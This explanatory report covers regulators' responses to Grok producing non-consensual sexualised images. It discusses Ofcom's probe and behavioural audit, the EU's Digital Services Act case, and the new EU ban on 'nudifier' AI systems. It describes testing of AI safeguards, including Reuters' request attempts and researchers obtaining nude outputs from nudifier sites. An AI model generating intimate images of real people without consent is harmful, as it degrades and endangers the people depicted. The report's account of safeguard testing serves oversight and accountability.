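In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix*, X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, removes such material and acts against the accounts responsible. The European Commission stressed that opening a case does not prejudge its outcome, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

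Regulators have also reached decisions and agreements with X on matters other than Grok. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct violations of the Digital Services Act, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports, but the Grok case remained undecided. In Britain, X agreed in May to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. X met these targets in the first quarter.

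CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that when X restricted Grok in January, Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but continued its investigation. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested the service using their own accounts and devices, which Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes as a behavioural audit. The audit is better evidence than X's description of its restrictions, provided that the researchers tried every route within Ofcom's powers.

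The second fix was to X's age checks. Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could still see age-gated pornography on X in some circumstances. X changed its systems immediately. On 14 October, Ofcom announced that it would stop investigating X's compliance with its duties towards children for now, including the duty to assess risks to them, and concentrate on illegal content. It made no findings on those duties and may return to them.

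This was a practical choice, because investigating every duty would take longer and the problem with Grok was more serious. Ofcom also pointed out that the age-check fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. But repairing the age gate doesn't show that X's assessment of risks to children was ever suitable and sufficient, and that question is now unanswered. If regulators did this routinely, a platform could release a feature without assessing it, wait for complaints and repair whatever the regulator noticed.

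Fixes also affect which penalties Ofcom can still use. It can fine a company for a past breach, but it can ask a court to block a site or cut off its payments only while the breach continues. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggests removing that condition, because a service can comply by taking its site down and then easily make it available again (Griffiths, 2026). A restriction on an image tool is just as easy to reverse. Griffiths also proposes a power to order interim action in urgent cases. That power would have suited the first days of January, when stopping the images mattered far more than deciding who had assessed which risks.

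### The EU's ban on "nudifier" systems

The European Parliament responded to the controversy by supporting a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban became part of the amendment that also delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Parliament passed the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, so it doesn't determine whether X broke the law in January.

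The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes two situations in which a provider may not put an AI system on the market. In the first, the provider intends the system to make prohibited material. In the second, the system has another purpose, but such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. People and organisations that use an AI system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

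The legal test for a general image tool like Grok therefore includes whether its safety measures are adequate. They must be in line with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited images. The assessment must cover foreseeable misuse, including ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. The provider must also correct failures that it observes or that others report. The preamble mentions training data, refusal training, filters, limits on use and detection of abuse as possible measures, but doesn't prescribe any of them.

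The word "demonstrably" means that a provider can't satisfy this test just by describing a filter. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a certain kind of request get through, a provider needs about 300 representative attempts without a failure for each route where the safeguards might differ. Forty-three attempts without a failure, as many as Reuters made in its second round, would only show that the rate is below about 7%. The regulation doesn't define "sufficiently", so a provider and an authority could still disagree about whether 1% is low enough. If rival systems refuse requests that a provider's system accepts, as they did in the Reuters tests, the provider will also struggle to argue that it meets the state of the art.

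The ban covers only some of the images that caused the controversy. An image of an adult is banned only if it realistically shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither, so many of the images of women in bikinis would remain legal under this ban. The campaign group's estimate of three million images therefore doesn't measure how many the ban would have stopped. The legislators defended the narrow scope as a proportionate limit on freedom of expression and business. The Digital Services Act still requires large platforms to deal with degrading sexualised images that the ban doesn't cover.

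The two laws also require different things. A provider with excellent filters could satisfy the ban without writing a risk assessment, although it would find it hard to anticipate "foreseeable misuse" without making one. A very large platform with the same filters could still breach Article 34 if it hadn't assessed the risks. Vergnolle wonders whether the EU should add new provisions when it hasn't vigorously enforced those it has. Her concern is fair, because the Grok case is still undecided after ten months. But the ban applies directly to the provider of an AI system, whichever app or website people use, and it covers small services that the rules for very large platforms don't.

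Most dedicated "nudifier" sites are small services of this kind, and on the ban's first day nine of the ten most visited were still accessible in Germany and Italy. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) reports with Benjamin Shultz that the ten had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard appeared to be a checkbox or warning asking users to confirm that the person pictured had consented. Under the preamble, a system intended for such images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, so a checkbox ticked by the person who uploaded the photograph is unlikely to qualify.

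Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph, because using a real person's would have risked the harm they were investigating. No site rejected it for its content, and six showed a nude result for free. This strongly suggests that the sites have no effective filter, but it can't prove a violation, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the photograph didn't exist. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest giving regulators full access to how these sites process images, or letting testers legally use real photographs that people have donated. Donated photographs would also make general tools like Grok much easier to check, because outsiders could measure the safeguards without relying on the provider's tests.

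National authorities and the EU's AI Office can fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, through which people find these apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading and whether they had properly assessed the risk. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.
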